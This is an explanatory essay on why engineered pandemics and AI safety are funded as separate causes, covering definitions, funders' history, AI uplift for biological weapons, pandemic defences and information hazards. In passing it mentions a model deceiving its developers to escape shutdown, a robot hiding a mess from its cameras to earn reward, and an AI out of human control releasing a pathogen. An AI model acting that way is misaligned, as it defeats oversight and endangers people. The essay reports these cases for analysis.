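# Why engineered pandemics are often treated as a separate cause from AI safety

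## The two fields and where they meet

An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that people made or modified, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. AI safety is, roughly, work to keep artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. People who try to prevent global catastrophes have mostly treated these as two problems, with separate staff, budgets and career advice. That division was easy to make when AI systems could do little to help a biologist, but it is less clear now that AI companies and governments test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and classify the results as safety work.

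Biosecurity and AI safety both count a pathogen made with an AI system's help among their risks. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a philanthropic funder's account of its work on outbreaks, treats it as a biological risk and lists AI alongside biotechnology as something that could make future outbreaks worse than natural ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, puts biological weapons first among the misuses of AI, ahead of cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* lists the same threat under malicious use of AI, and the first remedy it proposes is better biosecurity, which is nominally the other field's work.

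Some of this is only a matter of labels, and most of the labels have more than one meaning.

### The biological terms

No past pandemic is generally agreed to have been engineered. The 1977 influenza comes close. According to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the strain genetically matched one from 1950, which is consistent with it having come from a faulty vaccine trial. But a preserved natural virus is not an engineered one, so a clear example has to be hypothetical. Researchers have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, and a worldwide outbreak of the rebuilt strain would count as an engineered pandemic, whether it was released by accident or on purpose.

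*What is Biosecurity*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines biosecurity as the policies and practices that protect against the deliberate misuse of biology. The American rules on who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous biological agents are an example. Biosafety covers accidents, such as the 1978 leak from a British laboratory that caused the last smallpox death, a year after the disease had disappeared in nature. Pandemic preparedness is the ability to detect, contain and survive a pandemic from any source. For example, a stock of good respirators for hospital staff works the same way against a natural virus, an escaped one or a biological weapon.

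The word "biosecurity" has several meanings. NTI traces one of the first definitions to agriculture in the 1980s, where it meant managing risks to human, animal and plant health, and that remains the main sense in much of the world. In 2006 the World Health Organization added "laboratory biosecurity", which means protecting and accounting for dangerous material inside laboratories. Funders tend to use the word more loosely than NTI does. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) uses it to cover pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and research that people could misuse to do great harm, and includes natural influenza and accidents. A "biosecurity" entry on a funder's list usually covers all of these, most of which have no necessary connection with AI.

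A cause area is a problem that funders and career advisers treat as one item when deciding where money and people should go. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach* sets out three criteria for comparing causes: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (whether it already gets enough attention and money) and tractability (whether more funding would bring progress). The funder's staff have applied them to more than 200 candidates. Lead poisoning met all three. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, yet as Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it used to attract only $10 million to $15 million of philanthropy annually, and earlier projects had brought blood lead levels down. Coefficient Giving and its partners then raised over $125 million for a dedicated fund.

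A cause area is a unit for making decisions, so this method doesn't require cause areas to be independent. Two areas can share causes and even remedies, and it may still make sense to give each its own team.

### The narrow and broad senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and stay under human control. In the broad sense, it is work to prevent any severe harm from AI, including harm done by people who use it. Both senses cover a model that deceives its developers to escape a shutdown, but only the broad sense covers a model that obeys a user who wants to start an outbreak.

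*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the best-known example of the narrow sense. Its subject was accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its recurring example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or hide a mess from its own cameras because its reward depended on seeing no mess. The paper mentioned abuse of AI by people, along with privacy and fairness, as related problems, but left them to other researchers.

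By 2019 it was common to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. That year, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that these two categories were incomplete and added structural risk, which is harm that arises because AI changes the situation everyone is in. For instance, if better sensors and analysis made it possible to find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces, deterrence could weaken even though no system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one. For pathogens, the important category is misuse, because it includes using AI to help make a biological weapon.

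The meaning of "AI safety" kept broadening, and by March 2024 people were arguing about it in public. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the dispute for the news site Semafor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), thought people should name the specific concern they had. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the foundational work had always used a broad definition and that the narrow one was new. The 2016 paper partly supports each side, since it concentrated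 on accidents but treated fairness and abuse as related problems.

Opponents of a wide definition of AI safety objected to including bias, content moderation and the diversity of generated images, but biological weapons were barely in dispute. One attendee at a meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti of a worry that these political issues would be grouped with uncontroversial ones, such as bioweapons. Albergotti also counted bioweapons among the issues worth protecting. Yet Yudkowsky's general rule, that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently, would be equally good grounds for separating a terrorist with a chatbot from an AI system that nobody can stop as for separating extinction from unfair loans. He was speaking about bias and did not draw that conclusion in the piece.

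All three texts are now dated. On the point that matters for pandemics, people now mostly use "AI safety" in the broad sense. Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who use AI as a tool (misuse), AI systems that pursue the wrong goals (misalignment), or the interaction of AI with society at large (systemic risk). They chose this division because it helps show where to intervene, and they concede that most real risks will mix the categories. Meanwhile, governments have begun to change the label. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

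### Two histories

The biological field is much older than AI safety, although its name came late. According to NTI, governments worried about one another's weapons programmes for most of the twentieth century, and defence ministries did most of the work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, prohibits member states from producing, acquiring, stockpiling or using biological weapons.

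In the same year, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They had already held back from some experiments, and they agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated hazard. The meeting was about preventing accidents, which is now called biosafety. People still cite it as the model of scientists restraining themselves before a disaster. Weapons work and accidents both continued after the treaty and the meeting. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an apparent weapons laboratory in the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, and killed about 60 people downwind.

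The United States was slow to recognise the threat from private attackers. In 1984 members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella* to influence a local election, and more than 750 people fell ill. American oversight of laboratories outside government was still cursory in the mid-1990s. Then in 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. 80,000 Hours reports 22 infections and five deaths. That toll is tiny by the standards of a pandemic, but the attack led the United States to rebuild its Select Agent Program, a list of especially dangerous agents, so that it regulated all possession, use and transfer of the agents listed.

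A list of dangerous pathogens works only for those already identified, and developments over the next two decades cast doubt on that approach. By 2011, researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had produced bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals, and a long dispute began over "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Its defenders said it would help the world prepare for natural outbreaks. Critics feared that a pathogen would escape or that someone would use the published research to cause harm. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and ended the pause in 2017. The dispute made information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, a practical concern for the field. NTI names cheap gene editing, which became available after 2012, as one reason biosecurity specialists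 began to look beyond lists of named pathogens.

AI safety had nothing comparable at that time. Coefficient Giving's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found a handful of small organisations. Two of the main ones, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had annual budgets of about $1 million each. Mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention until early that year, when a conference and an open letter drew in well-known researchers and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Governments became involved even later. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, almost half a century after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

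In the mid-2010s, treaties, regulators, defence budgets and a public health profession already dealt with pandemic risks, while AI safety consisted of a few philosophers and programmers discussing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), so it would have been odd to treat the two as one field.

### One funder, two programmes

Coefficient Giving did more than any other funder in its area of philanthropy to establish engineered pandemics and AI safety as separate causes, and it left a fairly full record of how it came to divide them. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and before that it was part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

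In June 2014 Berger ranked biosecurity first among the global catastrophic risks he would choose, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) second and AI third. He liked biosecurity because it included both a credible present threat, natural influenza, and more speculative future ones in "a fairly coherent program area". The US government was spending about $5 billion a year on biosecurity and foundations almost nothing, so a small donor might influence a lot of public money.

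Berger was hesitant about AI. Most academic researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. Many did think accidents and AI-enabled crime were worth preparing for, but Berger did not count those as global catastrophes. He included AI on the list because machines might act powerfully on their own. His colleague Holden Karnofsky added a note that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did.

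By March 2015 Open Philanthropy had made biosecurity its top priority, and its first task was to make a full-time hire. The work needed a specialist because the field was complicated, it involved local, national and international bodies, and a newcomer would have to judge whether work on natural outbreaks also helped against engineered ones. AI looked important too, but there were few organisations to fund, and it was unclear what would still need funding after Musk's gift.

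The 2015 review mentioned "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents", so the broad sense of AI risk was present from the start, although the misuses it discussed in detail were surveillance, cyberattacks and military strategy. AI then quickly became a higher priority. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority, with one programme officer working on it full time and two senior generalists giving it much of their attention. Biosecurity was to get its own programme officer and at least $10 million in grants. In March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* named just two focus areas, biosecurity and AI.

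The recorded reasons for treating the two fields separately are mostly about hiring, existing funding and the maturity of each field. These are good reasons to have two teams, but they do little to show whether the risks themselves are separate. In 2015, no AI model yet made that question pressing.

When the organisation became Coefficient Giving, it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join, and it kept biosecurity and AI separate. The biosecurity fund has its own managing director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and Coefficient Giving lists eleven people on the team, more than 140 grants and over $260 million given. It funds respirators, sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and rules such as the screening of DNA orders. The AI fund is called Navigating Transformative AI. A March 2026 copy of its page, preserved by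 Longterm Wiki, lists its concerns as misuse, accidents, loss of control and other problems, and reports more than 480 grants. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a notice for grant-seekers, describes the fund as supporting technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and controllable, work on governance, and the training of people and organisations for both.

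The AI fund's remit includes misuse and the biosecurity fund's includes AI, so the two fields overlap, whether or not this was planned. The overlap also appears in funding. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a $4 million grant in November 2024 from its biosecurity programme to SecureBio, a non-profit that develops defences against catastrophic pandemics. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that SecureBio researchers co-wrote a February 2026 study of whether language models help novices with biology tasks. Many people would call that study an AI safety evaluation.

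Other institutions divide the fields differently. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a single $100 million initiative for risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, as an independent organisation separate from the AI Security Institute. *Great Britain*, the announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists the lab's first tasks as detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, which are classic pandemic preparedness. But the minister responsible told the press that the lab would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security", according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

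### Where AI meets an engineered pandemic

Much of the biological danger involves no AI. A state weapons programme, a careless laboratory or well-meaning research could cause a pandemic without it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because immune systems might fail to stop them. AI is relevant to biological risk in three ways.

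The fear is that a general-purpose model, such as the kind used in a chatbot, could give a person expertise they lack. In Grey and Segerie's strong version of this worry, one motivated person with such help might manage what once took a team of experts and a great deal of money. Researchers call the size of this effect uplift, meaning how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet and textbooks.

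A person may instead use a biological AI model, which learns from data such as protein or genome sequences and predicts or designs biological molecules. The fear here is more that the model could help create something new than that it could supply expertise the person lacks. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses do not infect people. According to the same report, a fairly small model can be enough for such work when its training data are good. If so, safeguards at the few companies that build the largest chatbots will not cover all the relevant tools, some of which come from university laboratories.

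Finally, an AI system out of human control may use a pathogen itself, even if no person wants an outbreak. This is the most speculative of the routes, but AI specialists are no longer the only people who raise it. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could lower barriers for bad actors and that increasingly capable AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology in harmful ways". Its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in grants that year.

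The definitions sort these routes differently, and that accounts for a good part of the muddle over which list they belong on.

| How the harm comes about | Narrow AI safety | Broad AI safety | Biosecurity as NTI defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses a general-purpose model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person misuses a biological AI model | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system out of human control uses a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
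| A laboratory accident, with no AI involved | No | No | No, it is biosafety |

The entry is marked "unclear" because deliberate misuse normally implies a person who intends it. A respirator would still help in every row.

People hold four positions on how the two fields overlap, and some hold more than one. The first is that the problems differ in kind, because an outbreak calls for detection, protective equipment and vaccines whatever its origin, while an AI system with the wrong goals calls for research on AI. The second is that the fields overlap but should still be ranked separately, because they differ in the size of the risk, the money already available and how much one more researcher would help. Many AI developers and regulators instead treat biological misuse of AI as part of AI safety, because they can test whether a model gives dangerous help and restrict it before anyone has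 a pathogen. Some biosecurity specialists argue that pandemic defence also protects against AI, because a system that escaped control could do less harm with a pathogen if the world were prepared for one.

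## The case that they are different problems with different remedies

People who think the two problems differ in kind usually argue that a field should cover the sources of harm its members understand. In an engineered pandemic, that source is a person with a pathogen, and an AI system is at most one of the person's tools. The main defences, such as masks and vaccines, work whether or not the attacker used AI. They conclude that the problem belongs to biosecurity, even if a chatbot helped the attacker.

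Engineered pandemics and AI safety can seem like naturally separate problems. In a 2023 exchange on an online forum about AI risk, someone asked why researchers paid so little attention to AI systems less capable than people, given that a malicious user might get biological weapons out of one. A commenter replied that this was a real problem, but that it was a biosafety risk (evidently meaning biosecurity) and had little to do with alignment, which is roughly AI safety in the narrow sense. This was one person's answer, but the view is common. Another commenter explained that the danger comes from the people who run the model and the weapon they make, so the remedy is to control how people use AI, whereas a system more capable than any human would present technical and social problems that nobody has faced before.

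The argument implicitly separates the two problems both by source and by remedy. These criteria classify a terrorist attack the same way, but they conflict when an AI system escapes control and releases a virus itself. That disaster belongs to AI safety by source but to biosecurity by remedy, because hospitals would still need respirators.

Existing fields also don't divide their work strictly by the source of harm. A hijacking starts with a person, and the aircraft is only the means. Airlines still lock the cockpit door rather than leave hijacking to the police, because airlines control the aircraft.

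### A person and a pathogen

The history of biological weapons supports the idea that AI is at most a tool. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of scientists working on biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and that they produced plague resistant to 16 antibiotics. Accidents don't require AI either. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), the United States realised in 2015 that it had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade.

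Biotechnology has also been spreading for reasons unrelated to AI. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023), a sceptical series on claims about catastrophe, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that as the technology becomes accessible, the pool of people who can use it grows thousands or millions of times larger. This raises the chance that the pool includes one of the very few people who would want a worldwide catastrophe. Ord's worry was about access to biotechnology and would apply even if chatbots did not exist.

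Stephanie Batalis made the argument from the biosecurity side in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She considered only the AI tools that existed in autumn 2023. Her central claim was that both novices and experts could already cause biological harm without AI. School courses, student competitions and training for pharmaceutical workers teach the basic science and some of the practical skills. Experienced scientists can rely on the published literature, which describes methods in detail so that others can repeat the work. A chatbot might save a novice some time, but Batalis thought it unclear whether chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search.

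She thought information alone was not enough, because a novice would still need practice to make each step succeed in a laboratory. She also made a point that helps the other side. People who had assumed that biological weapons were beyond them may be more likely to try if they come to believe, even wrongly, that a chatbot lowers the barrier.

Batalis worried that a sole focus on AI would draw effort away from more basic gaps. Two of these gaps were in US research policy, and safeguards in a chatbot would not close them. Policies on gain-of-function research did not clearly define which properties made an experiment a matter of concern, so people had difficulty applying them. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, added that most US oversight of research applied only to federally funded work, so a privately funded laboratory could do some of the same experiments with much less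 scrutiny.

This is a reasonable complaint, but attention to AI has not always come at biosecurity's expense. Batalis's own example of a useful physical barrier, a requirement for DNA screening in federally funded research, came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Concern about AI helped to bring in a biosecurity measure that would also work against attackers who never used a chatbot.

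Calling AI "only a tool" was easiest when AI systems just answered questions. In 2023, users of biological AI models needed to understand the biology and know how to program, so Batalis thought novices were unlikely to succeed with them. She said the models would become more accessible with a chatbot that could take a request in plain language, choose and run the right biological model, explain the result, and then guide the laboratory work or control the equipment. The early versions she reviewed could not take a beginner through the whole process.

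By 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with software tools, could do parts of this. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on practical molecular biology tasks that required analysis software and laboratory automation, including one task with a real experiment. The agents matched or outperformed a sample of human experts. Success on separate tasks does not show that an agent could complete a whole project, and another paper from the same month gives reason to doubt it. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) calls the handoff from a biological plan to a physical experiment "fragile" and finds that existing agents fall short of truly autonomous laboratory work.

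Suppose the gap closes and an agent does most of the work. The person who gave the instruction would still supply the intent, and the police would still want to arrest them. But what that person could do would depend on the agent's abilities rather than their own skill, and the people who build and test the agent know most about those abilities. ChaosGPT is a weak precedent. Somebody set up this agent soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and gave it the goal of causing human extinction. It had no means of doing so, but if a later version did, its user would have contributed little except the goal.

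Calling AI a tool settles who is responsible for an attack, but not which experts could have prevented it. Researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps attackers in practice, which is a separate question.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

The claim that the same remedies work with or without AI is easier to examine, because Snyder-Beattie has set out a detailed plan, which he first discussed publicly in the 80,000 Hours interview. He calls it the four pillars: personal protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs.

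Snyder-Beattie expects that ending a very bad pandemic would eventually require medicine, and that the rest of the plan would provide time to get it ready. Vaccines against COVID-19 took almost a year. Developers now aim for 100 days, but he pointed out that the Omicron variant infected about 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks. An attacker might also design a pathogen to get past existing vaccines, so he is not optimistic about having the right medicine ready beforehand.

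He has a speculative reason to think medicine could win in the long run, which he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so there should always be some molecule that can jam that machinery. Antibiotics already do this to bacteria, but designing such molecules on demand and making them quickly enough to matter is a long way off.

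Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. He said the model he brought to the interview filters out about 99 per cent of particles, which is a protection factor of 100. It has no valve, so it also filters the air the wearer breathes out. For two people wearing one, he multiplies the two factors to get 10,000, which he believes would stop even measles. He says a wearer can use the same filters for six months, and the mask fits 90 per cent of faces without training and keeps for 20 years in storage.

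The interviewer had paid about $50 for his mask. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident of getting the cost down to $10 and hoped for $5. Spread over 20 years, a $10 mask costs 50 cents per person per year. Masks for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could afford if governments did nothing. He estimated that masks for everyone on Earth would cost $50 billion if the $5 mask works out, or $100 billion to be conservative.

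These claims come from someone who was promoting the plan and recruiting for it. The factor of 10,000 holds only while both people wear masks that fit. If one of them takes the mask off to eat, it falls to 100. Beards interfere with the seal, condensation collects inside, and health workers dislike masks that make them look frightening and make their speech hard to understand. Snyder-Beattie volunteered several of these problems, and said somebody still had to find out how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours. He also said that $50 million would mean "no more pandemics in Norway", which is too much to claim for any mask.

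Protected buildings give people somewhere to take off their masks. They matter most against something that persists in the environment, as mirror bacteria might. Against a virus that passes only from person to person, he thinks protective equipment could be enough for a while. One option is to fill rooms with an invisible disinfectant vapour from the family of chemicals used in theatrical fog. In trials in military barracks in the 1940s, this reduced pathogens in the air by a factor of about 10,000. He expects a factor nearer 30 in an ordinary building, where air is always moving in and out. In the worst case, households would use a fan to blow filtered air indoors, so that air leaked out through the cracks instead of in. He said about 60 per cent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to do this. But this part of the plan existed mostly on paper, and when the interviewer asked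 whether it would be as foolproof as it sounded, he said someone needed to test it.

Detection is further along. Snyder-Beattie's programme funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which analyses wastewater from more than 20 American sites. It uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so researchers can find a pathogen they were not looking for. This would be most useful against a pathogen that spreads for years before anyone falls ill. HIV circulated for decades before doctors discovered it. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year the system would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1 per cent of a population, and called this "not very good". Detecting it at 0.1 per cent would take about ten times as much sequencing.

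All of these defences depend on physical facts about pathogens that an attacker would find hard to change. A filter catches particles whatever their genes, and drying out or ultraviolet light can damage very different kinds of microbe. Snyder-Beattie also uses this point to answer the common view that attackers have a permanent advantage in biology. He accepts that they have a cost advantage. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, and he estimates that creating the virus might cost a thousandth of that or less. But he thinks a government willing to spend could protect most of its people, because a pathogen cannot get through a wall. For most of the nuclear age, no amount of spending could have protected most of a country's people from missiles.

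The claim that the two problems need different remedies holds up well once a pathogen is loose, but not for prevention, which Snyder-Beattie calls Plan A and which took most of his budget. That budget funds work on screening DNA orders and on guardrails that would stop AI models from revealing how to make biological weapons. These guardrails are no use against a state laboratory that works without AI, and biosecurity specialists cannot install them unless the AI developer cooperates.

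Batalis accepts safeguards in models too, as "one tool in a larger safety toolkit". She divides the making of a pathogen into planning and physical phases, each with several steps, and looks for a measure that could interrupt each step. A model that refuses to answer interferes with the planning, but only if the planner relies on that model. Controls on materials and rules for laboratories apply later and affect everyone. This is a good reason not to rely on AI companies alone. But even when good respirators exist, a safeguard in a model needs a biologist who knows which answers are dangerous, and an AI developer who can make the model withhold them and check that it does.

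### How the two hazards compare

Another argument for separation is that the two dangers have little in common. David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) objects to reasoning from one to the other, for example by proposing that governments regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. If lessons from one field mislead in the other, there is some reason to keep the fields apart.

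Manheim begins with the attack surface, the computer security term for all the places where an attacker could get in. A pathogen's attack surface is its host's body. Human bodies hardly change from one generation to the next and have evolved defences over a very long time, and scientists study them intensively. A dangerous AI system could do harm through computers, power grids, markets, courts or elections, as well as through human bodies. Few of those systems were built to withstand an attack, and some are poorly understood.

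He finds a similar contrast in the defences. A treaty bans biological weapons, laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, and governments can redirect much of their health spending to an outbreak in an emergency. For AI in 2024, he saw mostly theory, at most a few thousand people working on the problem, and, optimistically, "a few tens of millions of dollars" a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since health spending also covers care unrelated to outbreaks. Snyder-Beattie believes that fewer than 100 people work full time on the very worst biological scenarios.

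The fields also differ in maturity. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases they must report and to which agency. Manheim, describing 2024, found no equivalent for AI. There was no agreement on what counted as an incident and nobody to report one to, and many researchers opposed any such rules. This part of his argument is the most likely to go out of date, but the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system of outside audits or incident reporting for AI. The same analysis finds gaps in biology, where American screening rules do not bind every private DNA supplier and health agencies often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

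One of Manheim's readers doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood, because the answer to most practical questions is "it depends", often on something nobody knows. Manheim replied that biologists at least have accepted, if expensive, ways to find out, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. Mirror bacteria are a more serious problem for his argument, because the immune system's long evolution might be of little use against them. They might also infect many animals and perhaps plants, so there would be much more to protect than the human body.

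Another reader thought the question was confused, because whether two things are alike depends on what you want to infer. Two men may have very similar hearts but like completely different films. Manheim was willing to soften his title, but maintained that people who publicly compare AI to pathogens usually do it badly.

Manheim set aside how the two risks interact, calling it a critical but different topic, yet that interaction is where the two fields overlap. If someone used an AI system to help start a pandemic, the pathogen, once released, would be like any other, and all the mature institutions of public health would apply to it. But some of the steps leading to its release would involve an AI system, and Manheim found hardly any standards for AI. His comparison is good evidence that biosecurity should lead the response, but it suggests that AI safety should lead on prevention, because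 the missing rules are on the AI side.

### Secrecy and openness

The two fields also have different norms about publishing. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, described a closely related contrast in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). A good computer security researcher tries to break into a new system, gives its maker perhaps 90 days to fix any fault, and then publishes the details so that others can learn to find similar ones. Kaufman thought this would be bad behaviour in biosecurity, where nobody can fix every human body the way a software company can send a repair to its customers.

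AI safety is closer to computing in this respect. Much of its research is public, including descriptions of how models fail, because other developers need to know about a fault before they can correct it.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains why biologists have reason to be more guarded. Security rules in biology mostly cover materials, such as a vial of virus, but information is increasingly the greater worry. The danger of a fact depends partly on who might use it. A sophisticated weapons programme would probably discover an easy fact for itself, so publishing it would help the programme little, but the same fact might get an amateur past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. The most dangerous information is whatever is hardest to discover, especially if people already know the rest.

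Their most alarming case is from 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed even vaccinated mice. Smallpox is a related virus, and critics said the researchers should not have published the result. Others thought publication had warned laboratories that might have made the same mistake, and it prompted work on drugs in case a vaccine failed. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a later case, in which scientists assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, and published their methods. Press coverage then spelled out the implications to a much wider audience than the scientists' own.

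Warnings can do harm as well. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. An AI company runs a similar risk when it announces that its model might help someone make a weapon, particularly if Batalis is right that more people might try if they believed a chatbot could help them.

AI also weakens some of the protection that biologists had. Lewis and colleagues suggested that scientists could sometimes rely on obscurity, for instance by writing in jargon only professionals would understand, but warned that this might not last. Batalis later noted that chatbots can translate technical material into plain language. This gives biosecurity specialists an interest in what AI developers do, even if the two fields are separate.

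Both fields' habits about sharing information apply to tests of AI models for biological misuse. If a model gives dangerous help, other developers ought to know, but the answer may be an information hazard. Testers can publish the score and withhold the answer, but readers then cannot judge whether the answer was any good. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of existing research, found that studies were often speculative and that their methods and transparency were limited.

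Secrecy can leave specialists misinformed too. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. At their request, the journal published the work without the genetic sequence. As Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually obtained the organism and found that, contrary to the original report, an existing antitoxin did work.

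People outside the field struggle to know whom to believe about engineered pandemics. In one online discussion, someone who introduces newcomers to the major global risks complained that even biologists and engineers tended to dismiss this one, because they had no access to the scenarios that worried the specialists. Someone replied that any scenario detailed enough to persuade a hard-headed sceptic might be too dangerous to publish. The alternative was to ask newcomers to defer to the experts, which nobody in the discussion much liked.

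Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that secrecy has skewed the public debate. Most of the people who understand the risks best work in laboratories, government agencies or national security, and they seldom write about them in public. Advocacy organisations fill the gap and have an incentive to focus on worst cases, so the public expects AI-enabled weapons sooner than practitioners do. This may well be right, but outsiders have trouble checking it because practitioners publish so little about their views.

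Bioterrorism at least has a historical record to consult. Second Thoughts counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Manheim told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". The record is a useful check on claims that attacks are easy, but less useful as a guide to what people could do with tools that did not exist for most of that time.

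Defensive research is easier to discuss openly. When Snyder-Beattie's team wanted to know whether an attack on agriculture could cause human extinction, a researcher assumed that every crop died at the worst moment in the harvest cycle and none would ever grow again, then asked how many people could survive. This avoided the need to list possible attacks. The researcher concluded that bacteria fed on natural gas could feed the whole US population for 500 years, using about 15 per cent of American gas production. Snyder-Beattie put the cost of the infrastructure at $200 billion in the interview and later corrected it to nearer $500 billion. Critics can dispute those numbers without learning how to destroy a harvest, just as an independent laboratory can test a respirator. Neither exercise shows how likely an attack is, and on that question outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust.

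## The case for ranking them as separate priorities

Listing the two problems separately also has a practical use, whether or not they differ in kind. A foundation with a million dollars left to give may have to choose between a company that makes respirators and a laboratory that studies why AI models deceive people. Even if its staff accept that an AI system could help someone start a pandemic, they still have to decide which grant would do more good, and for that they want to know how big each problem is and how much money it already gets.

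### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which closely match Coefficient Giving's three criteria. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person can achieve the most where a problem is big, solvable and neglected. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours says it multiplies the three factors, so even a huge problem ranks low if nobody can do much about it.

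For pandemics and AI, scale mostly means the chance of an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours illustrates why with two imaginary nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people but lets civilisation recover, and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive today matter, but far worse if future generations matter too, because there won't be any. A funder who instead counted only likely deaths over the next ten years might rank pandemics first, because pandemics have killed millions of people many times and AI never has.

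Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 billion doubles a field that has $1 billion, but adds only 10 per cent to a field that has $10 billion. If each equal percentage increase in spending removes the same share of the problem, then:

value of an extra dollar = scale × tractability ÷ money already spent

Tractability here is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would remove. The assumption of diminishing returns is convenient but can fail, especially in a new field. The first dollars in a very neglected field may achieve little if a funder finds few organisations to support, as Open Philanthropy did with AI in 2015.

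The method needs separate entries for pandemics and AI because all the quantities in the formula, including estimated size and budget, have to describe the same problem. If the two were merged, the money governments spend on outbreaks would make research on controlling AI look well funded, even though hardly any of that money goes to it.

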